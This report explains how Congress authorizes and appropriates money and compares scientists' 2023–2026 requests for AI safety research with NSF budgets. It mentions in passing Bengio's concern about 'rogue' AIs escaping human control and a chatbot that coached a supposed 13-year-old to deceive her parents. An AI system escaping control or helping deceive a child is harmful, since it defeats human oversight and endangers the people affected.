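# Public funding for AI safety research: what scientists asked of the US Congress and what it provided

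## How Congress pays for research, and what counts as AI safety research

AI safety research is research on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (making a system pursue what its developers or users intend), robustness (keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions or when someone tries to trick it), interpretability (working out how a trained model produces its outputs) and the measurement of dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. AI companies, private donors and the United States government each pay for some of this work. The debate about how much the government should pay focuses on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which is the main federal funder of university computer science, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Department of Commerce that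 houses a centre for testing AI models.

Since 2023 university scientists have told Congress that AI safety research needs large public investment. "Funding" can mean an amount that a senator proposes, an amount in a law that provides no money, an amount that an agency may spend, or an amount that has reached a laboratory. These amounts can differ widely. For fiscal year (FY) 2026, which runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, Congress had authorized $17.8 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), according to *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff that serves congressional committees. The final spending agreement contained $8.75 billion, according to *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science.

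### From a hearing to a grant

The path to funding usually begins with testimony. Scientists who testify to Congress about AI mostly do so before the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee or the House Science Committee. The Judiciary Committee is less directly involved in research than the other two because NSF and NIST are outside its remit. All three committees write policy but cannot provide money. After a hearing, members can draft a bill to create a research program, amend it, vote on it in committee and send it to the full chamber. The program is established in law if both chambers pass the same text and the President signs it.

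A law of this kind is an authorization. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, uses the term for any provision of law that gives the government authority to do something, and stresses that it brings no funding by itself. Many authorizations name a sum that is "authorized to be appropriated", a phrase that came into use in the 1920s. Under House and Senate rules, that sum is a ceiling. It is also a recommendation from the members who wrote the program to the members who decide its funding, who are free to disregard it. Even where an authorization calls for "not less than" some amount, Congress may provide less, or nothing.

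The House and Senate Appropriations Committees write the bills that fund federal agencies each year. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the steps. The President sends Congress a budget request, due on the first Monday of February, and each agency follows with a detailed justification. Each committee has twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one bill. NSF and NIST are both funded through the bill for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies. Each subcommittee also holds hearings, where the witnesses are usually agency officials answering questions about their own requests. The chair then presents a draft, the members amend it and vote, and the full committee does the same. The bill next goes to the floor, where in the Senate it may need 60 votes to end debate. So a professor who persuades members of the Judiciary Committee has not reached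 the people who write the funding bills, unless some of those members also sit on Appropriations.

The Appropriations Committees divide the year's total among their subcommittees, and a subcommittee normally cannot exceed its share. More money for NSF therefore tends to mean less for something else in the same bill, which also funds the Census Bureau and the Justice Department's statisticians. Congress does not have to follow the President's request. For FY2026, the White House requested $3.9 billion for NSF, less than half of what congressional negotiators agreed on.

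The resulting appropriation contains little detail. According to *Regular Appropriations Acts* (Stiff 2021), a grant of spending authority consists of an amount, a purpose and a period in which the agency may commit the money. NSF's funding is divided among six broad accounts. The largest, for research, received about $7.2 billion in the FY2026 agreement. The House and Senate committee bills for that year did not divide the research account even among the main branches of science. More detailed instructions appear in an explanatory statement, which the two Appropriations Committees negotiate to accompany the final bill. According to COSSA, the FY2026 agreement included $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers, and an instruction to NSF not to cut any research directorate by more than 5 percent from its FY2024 level.

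Stiff explains that such instructions, despite their wording, do not bind an agency unless the act itself incorporates them. The leading case, *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), arose when the Indian Health Service closed a program for Native American children in the Southwest that it had funded from a lump-sum appropriation. *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), a legal manual from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports that a unanimous Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The justices held that an agency may decide how to divide a lump sum, but warned that it may face political consequences if it ignores Congress's expectations. Saturno and Lynch observe that in practice agencies tend to do as the committees ask.

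In the last step, the agency obligates the money, which means it makes a binding commitment to spend it. NSF usually calls for proposals, has outside scientists review them and awards a grant to a university, then pays out the money over the life of the grant. The executive branch may refuse to spend what Congress has appropriated only in limited circumstances, but it can delay the spending. In early 2026, Riddle reported for NPR in *President Trump aimed to cut science funding* that the White House budget office had told NASA to pause money for a number of science missions after Congress had approved it.

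### Statutes without money, money without statutes

Because separate committees authorize programs and fund them, Congress may create a program and then appropriate nothing for it. The agency is still legally required to run the program but, as Saturno notes, cannot pay for it with money that Congress provided for other purposes. NSF has more flexibility than most agencies because its research account is so broad. It could probably support a modest AI program without a dedicated budget line, although the program would compete with everything else in the account.

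Congress can also fund a program it has not authorized, because the requirement to authorize first is only a rule of the House (since 1837) and of the Senate (since 1850). Neither the Constitution nor any general law imposes it. A House member can object on the floor to an unauthorized appropriation, and the chair may then strike it from the bill, but the House can waive the rule in advance. Once the bill becomes law, the appropriation is valid and in effect supplies its own authorization. Congress has kept funding programs this way after their authorizations expired. Often an agency does not need a special statute, because House practice accepts a broad grant of authority. NSF's founding act of 1950, for example, gave it the task of promoting the progress of science, which is broad enough to cover almost any AI project. Whether an AI bill became law is therefore poor evidence of whether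 its program received money.

### Stopgaps, emergency money and "up to"

All of this assumes that Congress finishes on time, which it rarely does. From FY1977 to FY2023, it enacted every regular spending bill before the fiscal year began only four times, most recently for FY1997. In other years it relied on continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that keep agencies running, usually at the previous year's rate. According to White House budget guidance (2025), these laws usually set each account's funding by formula rather than stating a dollar amount. They also typically bar new activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions*. This may hurt a young field more than the frozen total does, because a new AI safety program has to wait while established programs continue. However, Congress can write exceptions for particular programs, and under the White House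 guidance an activity is not a "new start" if the agency had authority to carry it out the year before, even if it never did.

Sometimes the stopgap lasts the whole year. The Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* lists four such years since 2000, and only the FY2025 measure covered all twelve bills. It gave NSF the same total as in FY2024 but left the breakdown unclear. The Congressional Research Service had no FY2025 figures for NSF's research directorates, so it compared them using FY2024 figures. GAO found an Energy Department budget document that listed $487.9 million as "enacted" for geothermal technologies in FY2025, whereas the FY2024 explanatory statement had directed $118 million to them. "Enacted" beside a program's FY2025 figure may therefore reflect an agency's bookkeeping more than a vote.

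Emergency appropriations do not count toward the ordinary yearly limits on spending. Congress mostly passes them in supplemental acts, after natural disasters or for military operations, but it can also designate part of a regular bill as emergency spending. The President has to agree to the designation. In FY2025 Congress gave NSF $234 million for major research equipment and facilities and designated it as emergency spending. President Trump determined that the need was not an emergency and cancelled the money. The Congressional Research Service still lists the $234 million as enacted, but NSF's budget request shows nothing for that account in FY2025.

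"Up to" before a sum has the same plain meaning as "not to exceed" and "not more than", which GAO reads as setting a maximum but no minimum. In 2002 GAO examined an appropriation of "not more than" $34 million for the United Nations Population Fund and concluded that the wording did not oblige the State Department to give the Fund anything. An agency may generally use money it holds back under such a phrase for other purposes within the same account. "Not less than", by contrast, sets a minimum. When "up to" appears only in an explanatory statement, even the maximum has no legal force of its own.

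### Four kinds of AI research money

Budget documents often give a single figure for AI, such as the $655.2 million in NSF's FY2026 request. A total like this can include four kinds of spending, and only the first is AI safety research as defined above.

General AI research aims to improve AI systems or the theory behind them, with goals such as more accurate image recognition, cheaper training, and proofs about what a network can learn. Research that applies AI to other sciences uses it as a tool to get results in those fields, as when chemists use a model to search for battery materials. Computing access means providing processors, storage and data to whoever qualifies, and its value for safety depends entirely on who uses these resources and for what.

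The hardest boundary to draw is between safety research and general AI research. Work on robustness can fall on either side. A group that studies how to stop attackers from hijacking an AI agent that runs a power grid is doing safety research by almost any definition. A group that keeps a crop-disease app accurate in poor light may use the same mathematics and publish at the same conferences, but the failure it prevents would waste only an afternoon of a farmer's time. "Trustworthy AI" is an even looser term, because funders use it for privacy, fairness and ordinary reliability as well as for protection against disaster. A project under that name might prevent a hospital system from recommending a fatal dose, or it might raise customers' confidence in a chatbot.

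In the figures that follow, money counts as AI safety funding only if the law, the explanatory statement, the call for proposals or the award description states that a purpose of the work is to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The word "robust" or "trustworthy" is not enough. If a program funds several kinds of research, only the part that meets this test counts. If nobody has published a breakdown, this report gives the whole sum as an upper limit and does not estimate the share. Computing access counts only to the extent that safety projects use it.

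This rule misses basic work that later proves useful to safety, such as a theory of why networks fail on unfamiliar data, developed by mathematicians who weren't thinking about safety. It also lets in applicants who borrowed the funder's vocabulary to win a grant. A researcher could fairly object that the line is artificial, since one technique can serve both safety and other purposes. Training models on human feedback, for example, grew partly out of alignment research and also made chatbots commercially useful. But a rule that counted everything that might one day help safety would include nearly all of NSF's AI budget, and the figures could then never show neglect of safety research, however severe.

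### One program, four figures

The amount Congress authorizes for a program can be much larger than the amount spent on AI safety research, as an invented example shows. Suppose Congress passes a law creating a Trustworthy AI Program at NSF, open to all four kinds of work, and authorizes $100 million for it for one fiscal year. The appropriations act provides "up to $40 million" for the program within NSF's research account. NSF receives fewer strong proposals than it hoped for and obligates $30 million, so it lawfully uses the remaining $10 million for other research in the account. Of the $30 million, $15 million buys computing time, $8 million pays for AI in medicine and materials science, $4 million pays for general machine learning, and $3 million pays for work whose stated purpose is preventing serious harm from AI systems.

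| Figure | What happened | A headline it supports |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million authorized | Congress created the program and set a ceiling | "Congress backs $100 million program for trustworthy AI" |
| $40 million appropriated | Congress let NSF commit up to this sum | "AI program gets 40 percent of its authorized budget" |
| $30 million obligated | NSF made awards | "NSF awards $30 million for AI research" |
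| $3 million for safety | Safety projects won some of the awards | "One dollar in ten from AI program goes to safety" |

Each of these headlines is accurate, but the larger figures become misleading when someone labels them "AI safety". A press release could then credit Congress with $100 million for AI safety, about 33 times what safety researchers received. A critic can mislead just as badly by comparing the $3 million with the $100 million and announcing that 97 percent of the safety money vanished. Congress never appropriated $60 million of that $100 million, and most of the rest went to work that the law equally allowed. Comparing the $40 million appropriated with the $100 million authorized shows how far Congress honoured its own authorization, while the share of safety research in the $30 million of awards shows its priority within the program. If NSF had published only the total of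 its awards, readers could tell only that safety research received between nothing and $30 million.

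## What university scientists asked Congress to fund

At a Senate hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for funding for AI safety research. According to *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*, he wanted the money to go to research on both short-term and long-term problems, rather than only to bigger models. A senator had asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make if it were up to them, and this was Marcus's third. His first two were a safety review before any AI system goes into wide use and an agency with the power to recall systems. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists the other witnesses as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM.

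Marcus (2023) was more specific in *Replies to Senate Queries*, his 13 June answers to questions senators sent after the hearing. He recommended funding research into AI systems that could reason about human values. He had in mind cases such as a chatbot, available to millions of children, that coached a user who claimed to be 13 on deceiving her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man. He didn't see how current technology could fully prevent such answers, and he considered generative AI a poor foundation for reasoning about values, so he was partly asking Congress to fund work on a different kind of AI. This was a request for safety research because its purpose was to prevent harm, but much of the work would look like general AI research. He didn't specify an amount or an agency.

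### Bengio's laboratories

On 25 July, ten weeks after Marcus testified, the same Judiciary subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on deep learning. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade studying how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. The third witness was Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

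The hearing was about regulation, and both professors focused mainly on that. Bengio (2023) made three recommendations in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, the first on new rules and the other two on research. To justify public funding, he first pointed out that industry had invested heavily in making AI more capable but "comparatively little" in dealing with its risks. He thought that AI might match human abilities within a few years, and that scientists and regulators would probably need longer than that to prepare. He also told the senators that no regulation would be perfect, so society also needed research on what to do if a dangerous system appeared anyway.

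Scientists would publish part of the research, covering AI safety and governance, and legislators and engineers would draw on it for regulations, safety protocols and safer ways of building AI. Bengio did not say how to divide the money between technical work and the study of laws and institutions. Nine days later, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), a note to a federal advisory committee on AI, he named academic laboratories as the recipients and proposed faster and larger funding for them.

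Bengio wanted the rest to be partly secret research on countermeasures against "rogue" AIs, meaning systems that have escaped human control or that someone has built to do harm. A network of highly secure laboratories in several countries would develop the countermeasures under multilateral oversight. He preferred a network to a single centre because independent teams would pursue more varied ideas and the network could survive if one of the countries stopped being democratic. The laboratories would ideally be non-profit and non-governmental, to keep commercial and national interests from steering the work. In the August note Bengio added that governments would provide most of the money. Researchers would work much as they do at a university, except that they would share classified results only within the network. They would pool expensive computing equipment and cooperate closely with the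 security agencies of the participating countries, perhaps beginning with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

These laboratories would probably struggle to stay independent of national interests while governments paid for them and security agencies helped define the threats they worked on. The plan also fits awkwardly into an American spending bill. Bengio did not say whether he wanted Congress to fund the network's American members or contribute to a common fund, as it does for some United Nations bodies.

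Bengio was equally open-ended about scale. In the summary of his July testimony, he called for major investments "on par with past efforts such as the space program or nuclear technologies". Later in the testimony he compared them to space exploration or nuclear fusion, though governments have spent far less on fusion than on space. In his spoken remarks at the July hearing, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he called for at least as much as the whole world was investing in making AI more capable.

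Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, was already receptive. He had read the written testimony, and he said in his opening remarks that a new federal AI body should write rules and also invest in research on countermeasures against out-of-control AI. He later cited the Manhattan Project and the moon landing as evidence that the country knew "how to do big things".

By the end of the year Bengio's plan had become more ambitious. On 6 December he took part in the eighth AI Insight Forum. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted this series of meetings with three other senators, separately from committee hearings. Russell, Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia and people from Anthropic and OpenAI also took part, according to Schumer's Senate office (*Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*). *Written Statement of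 Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) proposed several government-funded non-profit "frontier" laboratories, spread across liberal democracies. They would build AI systems at the limit of what is currently possible, so they would need powerful models of their own as well as ways of defending against other people's.

He argued that terrorists could use the most capable models if developers let anyone download them. But if one closed system were far ahead of all others, a single leak, a takeover by an authoritarian government or a loss of control could leave everyone else defenceless. In his view, several public laboratories that shared information would avoid both dangers, because if one system went rogue the others could help contain it. The laboratories would work on alignment and countermeasures, and their boards would include independent academics, civil society groups and representatives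 of other countries.

The plan would have had governments build the kind of system that Bengio feared. He saw this problem and warned against setting off an AI race before researchers had made progress on control. His main safeguard was democratic governance, which seems better suited to preventing abuses of power than to slowing a race. The plan would also have been expensive. At the July hearing, he had put the cost of training a large model at about $100 million. At that price, five laboratories training one model each would have spent about $500 million, not far below the $655.2 million that NSF requested for all AI research in FY2026. Much of that money, though intended for safety, would have paid for making AI systems more capable.

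### Russell's four lines of research

Russell came closer than Bengio to naming a federal budget line. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, he noted that NSF had recently created "a small program on safe learning-enabled systems, but far more is needed". He added that foundations and private individuals were paying for most AI safety research at the time, and even for part of NSF's program. He also cited the investor Ian Hogarth's report that eight organizations raised $20 billion in the first three months of 2023 to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), about ten times NSF's entire budget for the same period. AGI means machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant respect.

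Russell wanted research on systems that are safe by design, whereas developers usually train a language model first and then try to suppress its bad behaviour. In a comparison with nuclear power, he wrote that such fixes "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". He listed four lines of research that might work better.

*Learning human preferences.* In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, the system learns from the rankings what a good answer looks like, and developers use what it has learned to train the model further. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, has the model do much of the ranking by judging its own answers against written principles. This needs less human labour, but the model's rankings are not guaranteed to match those people would have given. Russell's research concerns assistance games, mathematical models in which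 a machine tries to help a person without knowing at first what that person wants. The machine must learn this from the person's behaviour, and its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting and to accept correction. Russell regards learning from human feedback as a special case of this theory. He acknowledged that the theory was far from ready to serve as a template that regulators could require.

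An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Russell proposed *formal oracles*, which would be limited to provably sound logical or probabilistic reasoning so that they could not deceive anyone or give an incorrect answer. A program that prints a mathematical claim only after a separate checker has verified the proof works somewhat like this. However, the guarantee covers the reasoning but not the premises, so an oracle with false information about a drug could still reach a dangerous conclusion through valid reasoning.

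Russell wanted "well-founded AI", meaning systems built from components whose meaning is precise and whose combined behaviour researchers can derive. Engineers do something similar when they calculate how much weight a bridge will bear from its parts and how they fit together. Deep learning doesn't allow this kind of calculation, because training adjusts billions of numbers at once and no one can work out from them how the system will behave.

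Computer scientists have long had techniques, called formal methods, for proving that a program does what its specification requires and for generating programs that come with such a proof. Few AI researchers use them. Russell argued that AI and formal methods would have to overlap considerably more before anyone could formally guarantee an AI system's safety.

Three of Russell's four lines of research lead away from the language models that companies were selling. He admitted that the industry was unlikely to drop those models while billions of dollars a month were going into them. His list contains nothing on measuring dangerous capabilities, so an agency that followed it closely would have paid for little testing of existing chatbots. He also conceded that none of the four lines would stop people who deliberately release unsafe AI. To stop them, he suggested hardware that runs only programs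 with a proof of safety, which he called "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

He also described a proposal by others, whom he did not name, for an international organization modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN pools many countries' money and talent to build machines that none of them would build alone. According to Russell, an AI version could do without a central research facility. It could coordinate and fund research, spread the results and work with regulators, and every country would have a reason to join because all would benefit from progress on safety. This version resembles Bengio's network, although CERN publishes its results and Bengio wanted some of his laboratories' work classified.

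Russell did not mention research money in his opening remarks to the senators. The passage on NSF comes near the end of a long written document, after sections on regulation, a new agency and international coordination. He also expected regulation to lead companies to fund some of the research themselves. He argued that if the government could pull unsafe products from the market, developers would have to study how to make their systems predictable. Bengio made the same argument in December, saying that companies would invest more in alignment if they had to prove that their systems were safe.

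Of the three, only Amodei named existing federal recipients in his opening remarks. According to Hendrix, he asked for money to measure what AI systems can do and to improve the methods of measurement, and gave NIST and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as examples of where it could go. He ran a company and was not a university scientist, but his request was easier to write into a spending bill than anything Bengio or Russell had proposed. Bengio's August note did ask for research computing, but only inside the secure network, where outside academics could not have used it.

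### One third for safety

In the autumn of 2023, Bengio, Russell and others called on AI companies and governments to spend at least one third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the request on 24 October and said the group included three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate. The paper later appeared in *Science* as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, with the same fraction. Its signatories include Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Dawn Song and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. According to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, the group addressed the request to major technology companies and public funders.

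There is no evidence that the group proposed the fraction to Congress. The paper's first version came out a week before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, and VentureBeat treated it as a contribution to that meeting. Bengio could have raised the fraction with American legislators at Schumer's forum six weeks later, but his written statement does not mention it. The proposal covers public funders, including federal agencies such as NSF, but no one had asked the committees that set NSF's budget to adopt it.

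One third is also less than Bengio had sought in July, when he told the Senate that safety research should receive at least as much funding as capabilities research. An organization that splits its AI research budget between the two and gives safety one third spends twice as much on capabilities. And because the third covers "ethical use" as well as safety, a funder could count research on privacy or fairness toward it, and much of that research has nothing to do with preventing serious harm.

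When the *Science* version appeared in May 2024, the group made one comparison using actual American budgets to argue for much better-funded oversight bodies. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* contrasts the $10 million a year for the US AI Safety Institute, the testing centre at NIST, with the $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. But the two bodies have different jobs. The drug agency inspects factories and decides which medicines may be sold, while the institute had no power to keep an AI model off the market.

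### Panels at the Capitol in 2026

Scientists were still warning Congress about AI in 2026. The best-known occasion was a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) described it as a discussion led by Sanders, and his office later confirmed that it took place. The audience was largely congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft. Sanders invited the speakers himself, so the panel was not a formal hearing, in which a committee calls the witnesses, can put them under oath and can send them written questions afterwards, as the Judiciary subcommittee did with Marcus.

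Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) listed the speakers as Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; David Krueger of the University of Montreal; and, by video from China, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Tegmark put the risk that unregulated AI would bring down civilization at well over 20 percent. Krueger said that three years of warnings had produced little government response and that the field was in "acute crisis". Xue called international efforts fragmented and said that China and the United States had a common interest in safety research. Krueger and Xue had both signed the one-third proposal and could have repeated it to an American senator, but Broadband Breakfast reported no request for research money from any of the four.

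One account to the contrary, Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), states that the panellists "urged funding and regulatory mechanisms" to reward safety-focused development. An AI system wrote this summary, and the site filed the event under a Senate committee that did not hold it. Even if the summary is accurate, the phrase could refer to incentives for companies as easily as to research grants.

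Sanders drew other conclusions from the panel in his 11 May *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He called for US and Chinese scientists to share technical information and agree on limits for dangerous AI behaviour. He also called for safe and effective models and progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence, but did not mention research funding. His critics were not concerned with research funding either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to foreign nationals telling the United States how to regulate AI.

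In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders mentioned that he had also held a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. In September 2026 Sanders planned a private briefing for senators of both parties, with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. None of these events shows whether university witnesses asked for safety funding at committee hearings in 2025 and 2026, and the panel's focus on treaties and regulation is not evidence that scientists had stopped asking.

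### Requests without prices

The clearest requests to Congress all date from 2023 and come from three people.

| Witness | Date and setting | Request | Sum | Proposed recipient | Safety or AI generally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | 16 May 2023, hearing; 13 June, written replies | Safety research, including AI that can reason about human values | None | None named | Safety, overlapping with general AI research |
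| Bengio | 25 July 2023, hearing | Open research on AI safety and governance | None; "on par with" the space program or nuclear technologies | None named until August, then academic laboratories | Safety |
| Bengio | 25 July 2023, hearing | Countermeasures against rogue AI | None; same comparison | Network of secure non-profit laboratories in several countries | Safety |
| Russell | 25 July 2023, written testimony for the hearing | "Far more" than NSF's small safety program | None | Researchers in the US, presumably through NSF | Safety |
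| Bengio | 6 December 2023, Senate forum | Alignment research and defences against dangerous AI | None | Several government-funded non-profit frontier laboratories | Safety, with large spending on building AI |

The table omits some academic testimony. Tegmark also addressed senators on AI in these years, in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), as did the Edinburgh philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (2023). Tech Policy Press lists Helen Toner of Georgetown University and David Evan Harris of Berkeley among the witnesses at another Judiciary subcommittee hearing.

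The scientists named no sum, so nobody can calculate what percentage of their request Congress met. The $32 billion a year that a group of senators proposed in 2024 is not a substitute, because none of these three witnesses had asked for it. Bengio's comparisons don't yield a sum either. At the April panel, Sanders said that four AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on data centres in 2026, which he equated to one Manhattan Project every three weeks. This puts the Manhattan Project at about $40 billion. Over four years, a program of that size would cost about $10 billion a year, somewhat more than NSF's entire FY2026 appropriation of $8.75 billion. Matching the world's spending on AI capabilities would cost far more, even if only a fraction of those data centres counted toward it.

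The missing figures also made the requests harder to act on, though a professor testifying at a hearing about regulation could reasonably leave them out. Someone still had to work out what a countermeasures laboratory would cost and which agency should pay for it, and persuade the Appropriations Committees to fund it. If no one did, Congress could leave the requests unfunded without ever voting on them.

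These requests were vague, but Congress's response can still be measured against them. Russell's "far more" than a small program rules out a cut or flat funding, so the yearly awards of NSF's safety program are a fair test of the response to him. The test for Bengio's request is whether the laboratories exist, and anything on the scale of the space program would be easy to see in the federal budget. A few million dollars more for safety would satisfy neither man, although a member of Congress could truthfully call it a response to their testimony.

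The one-third proposal allows a more exact comparison if an agency publishes what it spends on safety. One third of the $655.2 million that NSF requested for AI in FY2026 is about $218 million. But an agency could reach one third without spending more on safety. If it spends $40 million on safety and $160 million on other AI research, it could do so by cutting the $160 million to $80 million.

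## The CHIPS and Science Act: NSF budgets promised and delivered

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, passed the year before Marcus, Bengio and Russell testified, authorized $81 billion for NSF from FY2023 to FY2027. Five years at the FY2022 budget of $8.8 billion would have totaled about $44 billion. Russell's request for "far more" safety research at NSF therefore needed no new authorization. Congress could have appropriated what it had authorized, and NSF could have spent some of the increase on safety.

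### Schumer's $100 billion

The act grew out of a proposal that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate minority leader, made in 2019. He wanted the government to spend $100 billion over five years on research into AI and other technologies in which the United States was competing with China. In 2020 he and Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, turned the idea into a bill called the Endless Frontier Act, which would have set up a large new technology directorate at NSF.

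The directorate that emerged two years later, the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), was much smaller than Schumer had planned. Its job is to invest in new technology and help research reach the market. *IMHO* (Widder, 2026), an essay by a career advocate for NSF, puts TIP's share of the $81 billion at $20 billion. The yearly sums for TIP listed by the Congressional Research Service add up to only $16.3 billion. Widder's figure probably includes another $4 billion that the act authorized for fellowships, traineeships and scholarships.

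The $81 billion fell further short of Schumer's $100 billion than it appears to. It covered everything NSF does, from oceanography to teacher training, and more than half of it would only have kept the agency at its existing budget. Congress authorized an increase of about $37 billion.

The act itself appropriated more than $50 billion for the semiconductor industry, but for science it mostly set funding targets that Congress could meet only through later votes.

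AI appears in the act mainly as a technology in which the country should lead. The act gives NSF an initial list of "key technology focus areas" that includes AI, quantum information science, biotechnology and advanced energy. The NSF director must update the list every year. The section that sets NSF's budget specifies amounts for some programs, such as graduate fellowships, cybersecurity scholarships and mid-sized research equipment. It specifies no amount for AI research, and therefore none for trustworthy AI or AI safety. Alignment researchers could compete for money under the AI heading, but even full funding of the act would not have guaranteed them any.

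### Five years of budgets

The table below compares the authorized sums with what each President requested and what Congress provided. The authorized sums for all five years, and the other figures up to FY2025, come from the Congressional Research Service. The final FY2026 figure is from COSSA. The FY2027 figures are from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes cuts to research.

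| Fiscal year | Authorized ($ billion) | Requested ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) | Appropriated as a percentage of authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.90 | 10.49 | 8.84 (9.88 with supplemental money) | 74% (83%) |
| 2024 | 15.65 | 11.32 | 9.06 | 58% |
| 2025 | 16.71 | 10.18 | 9.06 (8.83 after a cancellation) | 54% (53%) |
| 2026 | 17.83 | 3.90 | 8.75 | 49% |
| 2027 | 18.92 | about 3.96 | Undecided in November 2026: 7.00 in the House bill, 8.83 in the Senate bill | 37% or 47% |

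Much of the gap opened before Donald Trump returned to the White House. President Biden never requested the full authorized amount. For FY2025 he requested about 61 percent of it, and Congress gave NSF less than he requested in each of his last three budgets. The gap widened most in FY2024, when a new law capped total spending. The authorization rose by almost a third that year, while NSF's funding fell by 8 percent because Congress did not repeat the $1.04 billion in supplemental money it had provided the year before.

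Congress had also given NSF less than earlier laws authorized. A 2002 law authorized the agency's budget to rise to $9.8 billion by FY2007, but Congress appropriated $5.9 billion. Two more laws, in 2007 and 2010, set a path to $8.3 billion by FY2013, but NSF got $6.9 billion. The shortfalls under the CHIPS and Science Act have been proportionally larger. In Congressional Research Service figures going back to NSF's first budget, the three years in which Congress appropriated the smallest share of the amount authorized are FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026, counting only years with an authorization in dollars.

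The record looks worse after adjusting for inflation. In 2023 dollars, NSF's regular appropriations fell from a peak of $9.5 billion in FY2020 to $8.6 billion in FY2025. That was only $195 million more than in FY2003, when very few people at universities were working on AI safety.

Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, is wary of laws that "loaded the agency with obligations and never sent the money". An agency with new duties and a flat budget has to cut something else to pay for them, and he shows this happening inside NSF. The main research account was $7,176.5 million in both FY2024 and FY2026, but TIP's part of it grew from $618 million to $901 million, or 46 percent. The six older research directorates, which cover fields from biology to computer science, lost $860 million, or 16 percent. TIP's growth accounts for only about a third of that loss, and most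 of the rest went to cross-agency programs, support costs and polar research.

### How NSF escaped a 57 percent cut

For FY2026 President Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from $9.06 billion to $3.9 billion. AI research was one of the few exceptions. He requested $655.2 million for it, 3.1 percent more than in FY2024. AI's share of NSF's budget would have grown from about 7 percent to about 17 percent, while most other fields would have shrunk by half or more.

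Neither chamber accepted the proposed cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $9.0 billion and the House committee $7.0 billion. A 43-day government shutdown then delayed the final bill until January 2026. The House passed it on 8 January, in a package with two other spending bills, and President Trump signed the package later that month (Zhang, 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*). NSF received $8.75 billion, 3.4 percent less than in FY2025.

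COSSA called this "a significant win" and saw the House's refusal to go as low as the President as a sign of continued bipartisan support. It was a win compared with the President's request, which Congress exceeded by $4.8 billion, but Congress still gave NSF $9.1 billion less than it had authorized for that year, and the budget stayed flat. This matters for AI safety because new fields usually get their money from budget growth. With a flat budget, NSF can expand safety research only by taking money from astronomers, chemists or other computer scientists, who will object.

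Funding for the research account stayed flat at $7.18 billion. COSSA's analysis reports a 14 percent cut to the account, but its FY2025 figure includes education money that Congress appropriates separately. Most of the cut to NSF's overall budget came from education programs, whose funding fell by 20 percent to $938 million.

Congress also cut NSF's operating budget by 21 percent, to the $355 million that the President had requested. NSF had justified that figure as suitable for an agency with a total budget of $3.9 billion, but its total budget was now more than twice that. NSF's staff had already shrunk by a third between January and July 2025, according to figures that the Congressional Research Service cites. Under the FY2026 request, NSF would also lose more than three quarters of its "rotators", researchers who come from universities for two to four years and help shape what it funds.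 These cuts could leave NSF with too few people to award the grants that Congress funded.

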